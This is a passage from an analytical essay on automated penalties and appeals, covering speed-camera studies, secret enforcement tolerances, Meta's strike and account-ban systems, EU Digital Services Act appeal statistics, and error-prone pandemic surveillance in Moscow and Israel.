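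Dušek and Traxler compared cars whose fastest journey was just above the cutoff with cars whose fastest was just below it. The two groups had driven almost the same way, but only the first got tickets. Over the next four months, a ticket reduced the share of journeys over the limit from about 30% to 20%, and journeys fast enough for another ticket fell by 70%. They also compared the same cars before and after their tickets and found no sign of the effect fading, even after two years.

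At 23 km/h over the limit, the fine rises from about $40 to $85. The same method found no clear additional effect on the average car at this cutoff, but it covered only about 16,000 cars, compared with 225,000 at the lower cutoff, and could have missed a modest effect. The higher fine did seem to matter when conditions favoured speeding. In Finland, where fines depend on income once a driver is more than 20 km/h over the limit, *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?* (Kaila, 2022) found that larger fines had a sizeable but short-lived effect on reoffending.

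These results support low fines for a first breach, since being caught seems to matter more than the amount. They don't show that a warning with no fine would work as well, because every ticket in Říčany carried a fine. The town's cameras produced just over 56,000 tickets for 48,422 cars, so replacing the fine for each car's first offence with a warning would have eliminated about 86% of the fines.

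### Bogotá and the price of a fine

Bogotá's speed cameras also have an undisclosed tolerance. Drivers can easily see the cameras and know that most of the city has none. The fine is about half the monthly minimum wage, regardless of the driver's speed or income. *Behavioral responses to fines* (Ferro, 2026) compares vehicles just above the hidden cutoff with those just below it, using data on 157,245 vehicles that exceeded the limit in front of a camera in the late summer and autumn of 2024. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a ticket by only 27 percentage points, mainly because police reject unclear photographs, and the analysis adjusts for that.

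A ticket made a vehicle 77% less likely to be caught on camera moderately speeding again within six months. It had no detectable effect on crashes across the city. Ferro argues that the method would have revealed a large effect, but only 3.6% of unticketed vehicles crashed and the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way, so even a halving of crashes could have gone undetected.

Ferro then used the vehicle's market price as a measure of the owner's wealth. Tickets reduced speeding among vehicles priced above the median but had no clear effect on cheaper ones. Crashes fell among the expensive vehicles and rose among the cheap ones. Ferro argues this is because people change their general behaviour only if they think the fine is fair, and a fixed fine seems less fair to someone with less money. Ferro therefore recommends scaling fines to wealth, or simply lowering them.

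Ferro did not ask drivers what they thought was fair, and accepts that education or trust in government could explain the pattern. The crash results are also hard to believe, because the estimated fall in the crash rate for expensive vehicles is 3.9 percentage points, although only 1.5% of unticketed vehicles in that group crashed. Ferro checked the results with a second method, which relied on the random assignment of photographs to stricter or more lenient police reviewers. Ferro again found that tickets reduced speeding only among the more expensive vehicles, but found no effect on crashes in either group. The finding on speeding is therefore more credible than the one on crashes, and it gives a city some reason to offer lower fines or instalments to people on low incomes.

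### Secret and public tolerances

Dušek and Traxler think that Říčany's tickets were more effective because the town kept its enforcement threshold secret. After drivers got a ticket, most of their journeys that had been too fast moved to just below the limit, rather than to 13 km/h over it. Journeys at 7 to 14 km/h over fell by about half, even though that speed never led to a ticket. Drivers had apparently learned that the town enforced its limits, but not where enforcement began. If they had known the threshold, some might have driven right up to it. Bogotá's transport office was worried enough about this to make Ferro agree not to reveal its margin.

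Neither study compares a secret margin with a published one, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Bogotá's drivers cluster just below the posted limit of 50 km/h, so people aim for a number they can see. But Czech law states the speed at which the higher fine begins, and Dušek and Traxler found no clustering below it. Kaila found none below the Finnish cutoff either. Perhaps few drivers read the statute, or they find it too hard to hold a precise speed. A tolerance would probably change how people drive if it were posted on a road sign, but publishing it only on the council's website might have very little effect.

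The case for disclosing the tolerance is that it, rather than the posted limit, decides who is fined. In July 2017 Říčany lowered its cutoff by 3 km/h without telling the public. A driver going 12 km/h over the limit could be fined that month but would not have been fined in June, and nobody outside the administration could ask why. Outsiders can't check whether a secret tolerance is the same at every camera or higher on the mayor's route to work. Officials and contractors know the number and can tell their friends, which brings back the favouritism that cameras are supposed to remove. Secrecy also keeps lawmakers from learning that the police consider a limit too strict to enforce as written.

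A secret margin is still open to the complaint that it treats drivers unequally, even though everyone who gets a ticket exceeded a posted limit and so had notice of the rule. An authority could at least publish the allowance for measurement error, name the person who sets the rest of the margin, announce when the margin becomes stricter, and have an auditor compare the settings at all the cameras. Nobody has yet shown that publishing the exact figure would make the roads more dangerous, and an authority that wants to keep it secret should have to show this.

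### Meta's strikes and training

Meta gives an account a strike for most violations of its rules. Meta's *Restricting accounts*, last updated in November 2024, sets out how penalties on Facebook rise:

| Strikes | Usual penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | No posting or commenting for 1 day |
| 8 | The same for 3 days |
| 9 | The same for 7 days |
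| 10 or more | The same for 30 days |

Meta's *Counting strikes* limits how fast people can accumulate strikes. A strike expires after a year, and for most violations Meta doesn't issue one if the post is more than 90 days old. If Meta removes several posts at once without notifying the user each time, it may count them as a single strike. Severe violations bring heavier penalties from the first strike.

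Since 2024, Meta has also let most first-time offenders clear the strike by taking a short course on the rule they broke. Meta's *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies* (2024) explains that the notice has one button to appeal and another to remove the warning. Users can take the course once in 12 months, but not after the most serious violations, and the post stays down. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, had complained that an earlier reform focused on less serious violations, Gizmodo reported. YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* describes a similar scheme with separate warnings for each policy. A creator who breaks the same policy again within 90 days gets a strike, while one who breaks it again later gets another warning and can take another course.

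Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) reports that over three months in early 2025, 7.1 million eligible Facebook users opened the notice, 2.6 million started the course and 2.1 million finished it. Meta had earlier reported that people who cleared their strike this way became less likely to break the same rule again. But those people chose to take the course, and Meta published no comparison with similar users who weren't able to take it. Most would probably have followed the rules anyway, since Meta estimated, according to Silicon Republic, that nearly 80% of Facebook users with few strikes don't break the rules in the following 60 days.

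In the survey at the end of the course, nearly half of the Facebook respondents said they hadn't known the rule, which is a good argument for explaining it before punishing anyone. More than 35%, or over 700,000 people, chose "You misunderstood my post". Some of them were surely wrong, but others must have been innocent. For innocent users, the course may remove the strike faster and more reliably than an appeal. But if they take the course instead of appealing, their post is never restored and the mistake doesn't show up in the reversal rate. Meta could fix this cheaply by treating the survey answer "You misunderstood my post" as a request for review.

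### Coded mercy as a second rule

One objection to built-in leniency is that it isn't mercy in the ordinary sense, because mercy responds to a particular person's circumstances and whoever programmed the tolerance knew nothing about the driver. A margin of 14 km/h turns a limit of 50 into a limit of 64, so a driver fined at 65 has the same complaint that a driver fined at 51 would have had without the margin. A fixed margin also doesn't help a driver doing 80 with a choking child in the back seat, because the programmer didn't have that case in mind. On this view, coding leniency produces a second rule that is as rigid as the first and that no legislature has debated.

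A uniform margin ignores circumstances, but leniency at the roadside often had little to do with them either. In Florida, which officer made the stop predicted a discount better than the location or any recorded characteristic of the driver did. A uniform margin treats everyone the same, including people who are bad at talking to the police. It also restores some of the slack in enforcement that, in Hartzog and colleagues' theory, lawmakers assumed when they wrote the rule.

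The disagreement is over how much discretionary leniency reflects things that ought to matter. For small excesses over a speed limit, it seems to reflect them rather poorly, so a published margin is an improvement. Emergencies are different because they are rare and varied, and a driver can often prove one with a hospital record. A person should decide those cases using written criteria and record the reason. Otherwise the outcome depends on which reviewer a driver happens to get, as it did in Bogotá, where police reviewers differed considerably in how many of their randomly assigned photographs they turned into tickets.

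### A penalty ladder

Suppose a city may set its own penalties for speeding past cameras on roads with a 30 mph limit. With invented numbers, it could combine the four devices like this:

| Measured speed | Notices in the past 12 months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 to 34 mph | Any number | No action |
| 35 to 44 mph | None | Warning letter with the photograph |
| 35 to 44 mph | One | £40 fine |
| 35 to 44 mph | Two | £80 fine |
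| 35 to 44 mph | Three or more | £80 fine, and a person considers whether to go to court |
| 45 mph or more | Any number | A person decides, with no automatic warning |

The warning remains available for as long as the system runs, unlike a warning period, which ends soon after launch. Fines start low because the Czech evidence suggests that the first ticket has most of the effect, and they stop rising at £80 because the Florida evidence suggests that ever larger fines are unlikely to reform persistent offenders. Notices count against the named driver, not the car. Drivers can submit an excuse at any step, including the warning. Submitting one suspends the penalty, and if a human reviewer accepts it, the notice also comes off the record.

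The city still needs a rule for breaches a driver commits before hearing about the first one. Suppose Carla drives past a new camera at 37 mph on her way to work and again on her way home. Her first letter arrives two weeks later, after ten working days and 20 breaches. A program that treated each breach as a separate step would send her a warning, one £40 fine and 18 fines of £80, or £1,480 in total. If the city's backlog delayed the first letter to six weeks, that delay alone would raise her total to £4,680, for 60 breaches.

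Those extra fines would not have slowed her down any sooner. *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024) studied tickets in Říčany that arrived up to three months late because of administrative problems, and a later set that the town randomly chose to send quickly or slowly. Drivers slowed down once the ticket came, and speeding eventually fell by about the same amount whether the ticket was prompt or late. But a delay of four weeks or more reduced on-time payment by 7% to 9%.

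The ladder should therefore treat all breaches between 35 and 44 mph before the first notice arrives as a single breach, so Carla gets one warning and owes nothing. After the warning, she knows about the camera and has less of an excuse. The city could then charge at most one fine a week until the next notice reaches her, and keep those fines at the same step of the ladder. If she sped every day for another fortnight while the second notice was in the post, she would owe two fines of £40.

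A cap lets someone who knowingly speeds get away with more. That is tolerable at 37 mph but not at 60, so the cap doesn't apply to breaches at 45 mph or more. The city can also shorten the free period by sending its letters faster.

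## Notice, appeal and repayment

Faster letters also help people who did nothing wrong. Anna, whose number plate a thief copied on to another grey hatchback, can prove her innocence most easily in the first few days, while her employer still has the car park video and her colleagues remember that she was at work. Two months later, she may have no evidence except her own account.

### What a penalised person needs

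Besides prompt notice, Anna needs to know the exact rule she is accused of breaking. "You committed a traffic offence" gives her nothing specific to dispute. If the notice gives the number of the order, the street and the hours, she or a lawyer can check whether the rule was in force. Online platforms often leave out the exact rule. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier studies of the EU's database of moderation decisions, which found that platforms mostly referred to their terms of service without saying which provision the user had broken.

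The notice should include the evidence, because people can often spot a mistake at once. The Greek driver accused of using a phone had to ask for the photograph that showed him scratching his ear, and some Dutch drivers had to file a formal objection to see theirs. Anna may see that the car in the picture has a tow bar and hers doesn't. The notice should also state whether a machine made the decision and whether anybody has looked at the picture. If nobody has, she knows it is worth asking someone to look.

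Anyone who receives a penalty has to be able to reach a person who can cancel it. A call centre that can only read out the status of the case is no use. The person deciding the appeal should also have a deadline that depends on the penalty. A month may be acceptable for a parking fine, but somebody has to decide an appeal against a quarantine order, such as the ones Israel based on phone tracking, within a day or two.

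While Anna waits, the authority should suspend the fine, the points and the deadline for any early-payment discount. Otherwise an innocent driver with weak proof may sensibly pay £50 now to avoid risking £100 later. Suspension is harder when the penalty protects somebody. If a user has threatened to kill someone, a platform can't simply reinstate them while it considers their appeal. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues suggest that platforms consider temporary restrictions during the review of a permanent ban. A read-only account, for example, would prevent the user from posting threats but let them keep their photographs and messages.

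If Anna wins, she should get her money back, but a refund of the fine may not cover her losses. In Queensland, the phone and seatbelt cameras wrongly doubled drivers' points, but the fines were correct, so refunding them would not have addressed the harm. The people who wrongly lost their licences may have had to pay for taxis or give up work. An authority could pay a fixed sum for each day of a wrongful ban, and more to anyone who can document a larger loss. Paying the fixed sum automatically would avoid the false claims that compensation invites, since the authority already knows whose licence it suspended by mistake and for how long.

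The authority must also recalculate any later penalties that depended on the wrong one. Suppose a driver on the ladder of rising fines gets a warning, then a £40 fine, then an £80 fine, and then proves that the warning was a mistake. The second notice should have been the warning and the third should have been a £40 fine. The driver paid £120 instead of £40, so the authority owes the driver £80.

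### Meta's account bans

People who lose a social media account often get much less than this. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal on Facebook and Instagram, where they had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta told her it had flagged both accounts for deletion because of fraud and deception. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review.

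Until this year, the Oversight Board could review Meta's decisions about individual posts but not its account bans. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, is the Board's first decision on a permanent ban. Meta referred the case to the Board as a pilot.

The case was easy in some respects. In 2025 Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist, and a third used a sexual insult against her. She complained to people she knew at Meta, who asked internal teams to review the posts. After the first review, Meta removed only the insult. After the second, it recognised the threats and disabled the account, which was also close to the number of strikes that leads to an automatic ban.

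The Board upheld the ban because it considered the two pictures credible threats to shoot the journalist and encouragement to others to do so. It found no sign that the threats were figurative, and no news or public debate in the posts that could justify keeping them up. The user had carried on despite numerous strikes. The Board concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to protect the journalist.

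More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission, and most had little to do with threats to journalists. They came largely from users who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others lost their accounts after strangers broke in and used them. People reported that they couldn't appeal or download their content, or that Meta rejected their appeals within moments. Some opened a new account just to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support staff, and still got no useful help. Meta then banned some of the new accounts because banned users may not open another.

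The Oversight Board published a comment from an Italian who had run a Facebook page for over ten years. Meta suspended the page after a trademark complaint. The complainant later withdrew the complaint on Meta's own form, but Meta still refused to restore the page.

The commenters were self-selected and nobody verified what they said, so their comments can't show how often Meta makes mistakes. But the comments describe similar failures at each stage of the process, and the Board has received complaints like them since 2020. McConnell, a member of the Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. McConnell accepts that Meta has legitimate reasons for many of these bans, but says that many others are both inexplicable and unexplained.

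The Board criticised several parts of the system. Meta bans people either at once for an "egregious" violation or after enough strikes, but its public pages don't explain clearly which violations lead to which kind of ban. The pages also contradict each other on how many strikes lead to a 30-day block on posting. Meta's published ladder of penalties sets the number at ten, but another page sets it at five.

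Instagram has almost no graduated penalties. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking the rules, and only stops them from broadcasting live. It had imposed this restriction on the banned user ten times, seven of them for 30 days. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, and the posts in this case weren't live broadcasts, so the restriction did nothing to prevent more of them. The Board suggested that temporarily blocking users from posting would be more likely to change their behaviour. It also wanted clearer criteria for immediate bans, and the option of a long but temporary suspension when there are mitigating circumstances.

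The Board's advice on appeals closely matches what Anna needs. Users should get prompt notice of the rule and the penalty, learn what part automation played, and still be able to see the reasons and the status of their appeal after a ban. They should also be able to explain in writing why they think the decision was wrong. The Board added that rerunning the same automated process on the same inputs is not an effective appeal. But it did not ask Meta to pay compensation, to soften a ban while an appeal is pending, or to publish how many bans it reverses.

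The Board offered this advice to the whole industry as "good practices". It made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, although press coverage called the advice recommendations. The distinction matters because Meta has to answer formal recommendations within 60 days, though it doesn't have to follow them. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* quotes a statement in which Meta welcomed the decision and promised initial responses after a review, but did not commit to any changes.

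Meta has since referred another ban to the Board. The case, announced on 2 December in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), concerns an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. The user had posted nothing else and did not appeal. The Board said in June that it expected to issue formal recommendations in future account cases, so Meta may finally have to respond to recommendations in this one.

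### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must set out the facts, the law or rule that the platform applied, whether automation played a part, and how to appeal. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and forbids the platform to decide complaints solely by automated means. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform. That body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision is not binding.

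The latest figures come from the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis on Kieran Maynard's website, counts 45.3 million complaints for which very large platforms disclosed the outcome. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of these cases. The reversal rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN, with TikTok at 46.2%. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not report how many succeeded.

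Very few users then take their dispute to an outside body. The same reports record 14,989 such disputes in those six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints.

| Who decided | Period | Cases decided | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platforms themselves | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| All outside bodies | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | April 2025 to March 2026 | About 10,300 | 88% |
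| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | About 2,900 | 59% |

The rates above 80% are misleading. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube among others, asks the platform for the disputed post. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. The Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that 72% of its decisions were defaults, which don't establish whether the platform was right. The 85.5% probably includes many defaults too. The European Commission's earlier figure, for the first half of 2025, was 52% of closed cases.

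Many of the disputes behind the 59% came from people who wanted a platform to remove somebody else's post. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 52% of the cases it could examine where the user's own content had been removed, and in 35% of those where an account had been suspended. But it could examine fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 suspension disputes within its remit. Platforms often said that they couldn't find the content, or sent something else, such as the text of the user's profile.

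A default decision in the user's favour is less useful than it sounds, because the platform doesn't have to restore the account and the Centre doesn't consistently learn whether it has. The process can work when a platform cooperates. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed a nude picture that met its rules, and Meta restored it in March 2026. But the Centre doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, two of the main subjects of the comments to the Oversight Board. People whom Meta wrongly labels as child abusers therefore have to seek help elsewhere, although this is perhaps the worst mistake Meta can make about a user.

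Platforms may also be failing to comply with the rules on internal complaints. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* lists internal complaint handling among the duties on which auditors gave platforms the most negative opinions. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a written question from January, asks how the Commission enforces the ban on fully automated complaint decisions.

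Platforms may also stop handling complaints from users who keep filing manifestly unfounded ones. They did this 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them on YouTube, which had the lowest reversal rate of the large platforms. YouTube may receive more unfounded complaints, but a platform that wrongly rejects complaints will also tend to conclude that its users complain without reason. An auditor should check a sample of the complaints judged unfounded.

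### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate. The 39% rate doesn't mean platforms got four in ten of all their decisions wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, as with YouTube's removals in 2020.

Suppose an authority issues 10,000 penalties, of which 1,000 are wrong. If 30% of the wrongly penalized people appeal, and 5% of the other 9,000 do too, reviewers receive 300 valid appeals and 450 invalid ones. If they decide all 750 correctly, the reversal rate is 40%, although only 10% of the penalties were wrong. The 700 wrongly penalized people who did not appeal get no remedy.

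In general, if e is the share of penalties that are wrong, a the share of wronged people who appeal and b the share of everyone else who appeals, then

reversal rate = e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

The error rate is one of three unknowns on the right side of the formula, so very different systems can have the same reversal rate. The formula also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. The table changes one or two of the invented numbers at a time.

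| Situation | Wrong penalties | Appeals | Reversal rate | Wronged people left with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,000 | 750 | 40% | 700 |
| Only 1% of rightly penalised people appeal | 1,000 | 390 | 77% | 700 |
| Reviewers reject half of the valid appeals | 1,000 | 750 | 20% | 850 |
| Only 200 penalties are wrong, and 1% of rightly penalised people appeal | 200 | 158 | 38% | 140 |

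The system in the last row makes a fifth as many mistakes as the original, yet its reversal rate is almost the same. In the third row, the reversal rate halves because the appeals process is worse. An agency that gives its staff a target of a low reversal rate therefore rewards them for rejecting good appeals. The difference between error rates and reversal rates also explains how Meta can estimate that about one in ten of its removals is wrong while large social platforms reverse 30% or more of the decisions that users contest.

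To estimate the error rate, an agency has to check a random sample of all penalties, including uncontested ones. The reversal rate is still useful, because if it suddenly doubles for one camera or rule, something has probably changed there.

### From one appeal to every similar case

Most of the harm in this example falls on the 700 people who never appealed. Some didn't have time, and others assumed the camera must be right. More generous appeal rules would help only some of them. The authority can help many more by finding what caused the error in each successful appeal and searching for every other case with the same cause.

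Suppose 600 of the 1,000 wrong penalties come from one mistake on a map and the other 400 are unrelated. With individual appeals alone, 300 people get their money back. If the first successful appeal about the map leads to a search for every penalty the mistake caused, all 600 people affected get refunds, and so do the 120 of the other 400 who appeal successfully. The number of people without a refund drops from 700 to 280.

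Reviewers have to record specifically why they reversed a penalty, because a reason like "customer complaint upheld" is too vague to search for. The system also has to store the legal order number, camera, software version, map version and reviewer's name with each case. The authority can then find every ticket that relied on the same faulty entry, as New York needed to do when its bus cameras ticketed legally parked cars. It should write to the people affected and repay them without waiting for them to apply. If checking each case would cost more than the fine, the authority should refund everyone in the group, even though some of them did break the rule.

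A search can also reveal that a mistake is much bigger than it looked, as when one English motorist's challenge exposed a national fault in speed cameras. This gives an agency a motive not to look. The law or the contract should require the search and set a deadline for it, and the person in charge shouldn't be the one whose budget pays for the refunds.

Some causes affect only one person. If someone has copied Anna's plate, a search of other drivers' tickets will find nothing, but a search for her own plate may turn up three more notices on their way to her. On a platform, a moderator who restores a post can look for identical copies that the same classifier removed. The Italian page owner needed an even simpler remedy. When a trademark complaint is withdrawn, the system should automatically reopen every penalty based on it.

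### The burden of proof in camera cases

Ray Shover, the Florida man ticketed for passing a school bus on a scooter he did not own, faced a $225 fine and at first thought the notice was a scam. FOX 35, an Orlando television station, reports that the plate in the photograph was too blurred to read reliably. BusPatrol, the company that runs the cameras, said it tickets the wrong owner only in "extremely rare circumstances". The Miami-Dade sheriff's office cancelled the ticket after the station made calls on Shover's behalf.

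Other people have needed similar help. The journalist in the Oversight Board's case used her contacts at Meta to get the company to act. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over, and made no progress until the *New York Times* intervened, according to Constantin. An appeals process that works mainly for people who know an employee or a reporter will leave most mistakes in place.

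In Shover's case, it is easy to confuse whether the picture showed his vehicle with whether he was driving it. Camera laws often presume that the registered owner was the driver. News4JAX's *A South Florida judge ruled against a red-light camera ticket law* (2026) explains that in Florida, owners often have to identify the driver or complete an affidavit to avoid the fine for running a red light. But the presumption only makes sense once the authority knows whose vehicle it was, and Shover had to show that the vehicle wasn't his even though nobody had properly established that it was.

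The presumption is now in dispute in Florida. In March 2026, Broward County judge Steven DeLuca dismissed a ticket from a red-light camera in the city of Sunrise, Carscoops reported. He considered such cases "quasi-criminal", according to WFTV, so the government would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt who was driving. Mid Bay News quotes his finding that the statute "impermissibly shifts the burden of proof to the accused", and reports that the ruling could affect enforcement across Florida if a higher court upholds it.

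The case for presuming that the owner was driving is that many cameras photograph only the back of the car, and the owner usually knows who was driving. If the authority had to prove the driver's identity every time, owners could avoid most tickets by saying nothing. But owners don't always know, and some have to choose between paying and naming a relative. Suppose owners are driving in 85% of camera cases. That alone would not justify fining every owner if a wrong fine is nine times as bad as a missed breach, because a fine would then require a 90% probability that the owner was driving.

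The burden of proof could reasonably depend on the penalty. For a small fine with no points, a legislature can make the owner responsible for the car whoever drives it, as many places do with parking. The authority would then need to prove only that it has the right vehicle, with a legible plate and a matching make and colour, so a blurred picture of a scooter would not be enough. Points and driving bans penalise a person, so the authority should have to prove who was driving once the owner has signed a statement denying that they were. It can prosecute people who lie in those statements.

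Rules that send the notice to the owner can also be unfair to the actual driver. Courthouse News reported on June Dhar, whom a Fort Lauderdale camera caught in a rental car. The city sent the notice to the rental company, which had to name her. Florida law at the time generally gave drivers named this way a more expensive citation. Unlike an owner, Dhar never got the chance to pay the ordinary $158. The courts held that this violated her rights to due process and equal protection.

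### The cost of human appeals

Having people decide appeals against fines is fairly cheap. If each of the 750 appeals in the earlier example takes a reviewer 20 minutes, they take 250 hours in total, which costs £7,500 at £30 an hour. That is 75p for each of the 10,000 penalties, and an authority that collects £100 per penalty should be able to afford that.

Platforms have far more cases and usually earn nothing from a penalty. Reviewing the 45.3 million EU complaints at five minutes each would take about 3.8 million hours, or some 4,700 full-time reviewers if each can work 800 hours in half a year. That number is large but not absurd for a group of companies that includes Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok. However, five minutes is too short for a complicated dispute, and the total excludes Google Search and complaints from outside the EU.

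If every banned account had a right to human review, spammers could overwhelm the reviewers with appeals. Skeadas and colleagues point out that one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts a second, while a human review is expensive. They would therefore reserve mandatory human review for established accounts that a person runs. This would cover the Hansons' business and the ten-year-old Italian page, but it would do less for a genuine newcomer, who could perhaps earn a review by confirming their identity.

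Outside appeals bodies also need funding. RTÉ (2025) reported that Appeals Centre Europe charges platforms a fee for each case and users nothing. This has the advantage that a platform can save money by correcting its mistakes before a case reaches the centre.

The case for using machines in appeals is stronger than the angry comments suggest. The Centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, a long time for a business without its customers. A model can read an appeal in any major language within seconds. Meta told the *New York Times* that its new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. But those figures don't show how well the new tools handle appeals, and a system that reviews its own decision is likely to repeat its mistake. SMEX, a digital rights group, notes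 that the Oversight Board has advised Meta not to let human reviewers hear appeals against their own decisions, and software shouldn't do so either.

A machine that helps with appeals should therefore have something new to work with, such as the user's explanation, the surrounding conversation or a different model. It should also have more freedom to cancel penalties than to confirm them. Suppose it immediately cancels 200 of the 300 wrong penalties in the earlier example, along with ten correct ones. Reviewers then have 540 appeals to read instead of 750, and no appellant loses before a person has considered the case. In the EU, qualified staff would still have to supervise the cancellations, because the ban on deciding complaints solely by automated means makes no exception for decisions in the user's favour.

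People will learn what to write to get an automated appeal granted. This hardly matters for a removed holiday photograph, but it would for an account used to threaten a journalist, so a person should decide whether to grant or deny appeals in cases like that. Hackers also target software that can restore access to accounts. In May 2026, according to Constantin, they used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A machine that handles appeals should therefore be able to lift a penalty, but not to change the email address or password that controls the account.

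## How faulty rules and misuse became oppression in pandemic systems

An appeal helps only if the people in charge accept that their system makes mistakes. In May 2020, as Muscovites complained about fines from a quarantine app, the head of the city's IT department said that "no fines were issued by mistake", according to Human Rights Watch (2020). Israel and the Chinese city of Zhengzhou also used phones to restrict people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic. All three places fined or confined people who had done nothing wrong. In Moscow and Israel this happened mainly because the systems relied on poor proxies, but in Zhengzhou officials did it on purpose.

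### Moscow's selfie requests

Moscow began using an app called Social Monitoring in April 2020. A decree by the mayor required anyone with symptoms of a respiratory illness, including children, and everyone they lived with to stay at home for two weeks. Doctors had patients sign a quarantine notice whose small print required them to install the app. The notice didn't explain how to use the app or what would lead to a fine. Patients who refused to sign risked forced hospitalisation.

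The app tracked the phone's location. Because people could leave their phones at home, it also requested selfies at random times. The city automatically fined patients 4,000 roubles (about $56) for missing a request, even if they had stayed at home as the rule required.

Luxmoore reports in *As Russia Lifts Lockdowns, Expanded Surveillance Network May Remain* that Marina Khublarova, a mother of seven, got requests to photograph herself every two hours, day and night. They continued after she went into hospital, where she switched on the lights in a ward she shared with four other patients so she could take the picture. On 19 May she received a letter about two fines, one for leaving her flat and one for failing to send a photograph. Both were for 30 April, the day an ambulance had come for her.

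At that rate, a two-week quarantine involves 168 requests. If a patient never goes out and has a 99% chance of answering each request, the chance of answering all of them is 0.99¹⁶⁸, or about 18%, which leaves an 82% chance of at least one fine. Other users may have had fewer requests, but a rule that fines people for each missed request will punish nearly everyone if the requests come often enough.

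By 20 May about 60,000 people had installed the app and the city had issued 53,000 fines. Fewer than 53,000 of the app's users were fined, because 30% of those fined had several fines and some had never installed the app.

A poor proxy can't explain all the mistakes. Inquirer's *Virus-tracking app angers thousands in Moscow with fines* (2020), an Associated Press report, describes Svetlana Bystrova, who hadn't installed the app but got two fines because it had supposedly detected her outside her flat. The journalist Alexander Murashev told Euronews he got a fine for not using the app during a period before its release. Patients who had recovered also risked being fined, because they had to leave home to get the clinic certificate that would end the monitoring.

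By the end of May, the city had received more than 2,500 complaints, and people had filed over 200 lawsuits. The mayor's deputy chief of staff ruled out an amnesty, saying people could contest their fines. Leonid Solovyov, whose legal aid group was helping more than 100 of them, said they had to prove they had done nothing wrong, while the authorities relied on data from the app.

The city cancelled 468 fines because it had requested the selfies in the middle of the night. That was under 1% of the roughly 54,000 fines issued by then, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that there had been no mistakes. Irina Karabulatova, a professor who hadn't left her bed for over a year, got an apology and had her two fines cancelled after her story made national headlines. Maria Alexeyeva, a nurse whose app kept crashing, owed $620, more than her monthly wage, for 11 fines. After officials promised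 to cancel them all, her mother was fined.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the wrongful fines. The authorities maintained that the people they fined had repeatedly broken quarantine, and some surely had. Human Rights Watch estimated that hundreds, if not thousands, of people were wrongly fined. It also warned that the app might discourage people from seeking tests or treatment, which would have undermined the purpose of the quarantine.

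### Israel's phone tracking

Israel's system decided who had to quarantine and didn't punish people who broke it. But two weeks' confinement, with heavy fines or even prison for going out, is harsher than many penalties, and the orders depended on a proxy, as Moscow's fines did.

In March 2020 the Israeli government authorised the Shin Bet, its domestic security service, to use its counter-terrorism phone-tracking tool to find people who had been near a confirmed patient, meaning within two metres for at least 15 minutes. The health ministry then texted them an order to quarantine. Phone data can't reliably measure two metres or detect a wall. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) gives the example of the system treating people on different floors of the same building as close contacts. As Toch (2020) notes in *Eroding Trust*, the system didn't tell people where or exactly when the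 contact had happened, so they had little basis for disputing the order.

Shin Bet's tracking stopped in June and resumed on 1 July. In the first week, 70,949 people got a message to quarantine, according to figures from a health ministry official in The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet's tracking system*. At first they could not appeal, and when the ministry began taking appeals a few days later, calls overwhelmed its hotline. About a third of the recipients appealed, and the ministry released 54% of those, close to 12,000 people.

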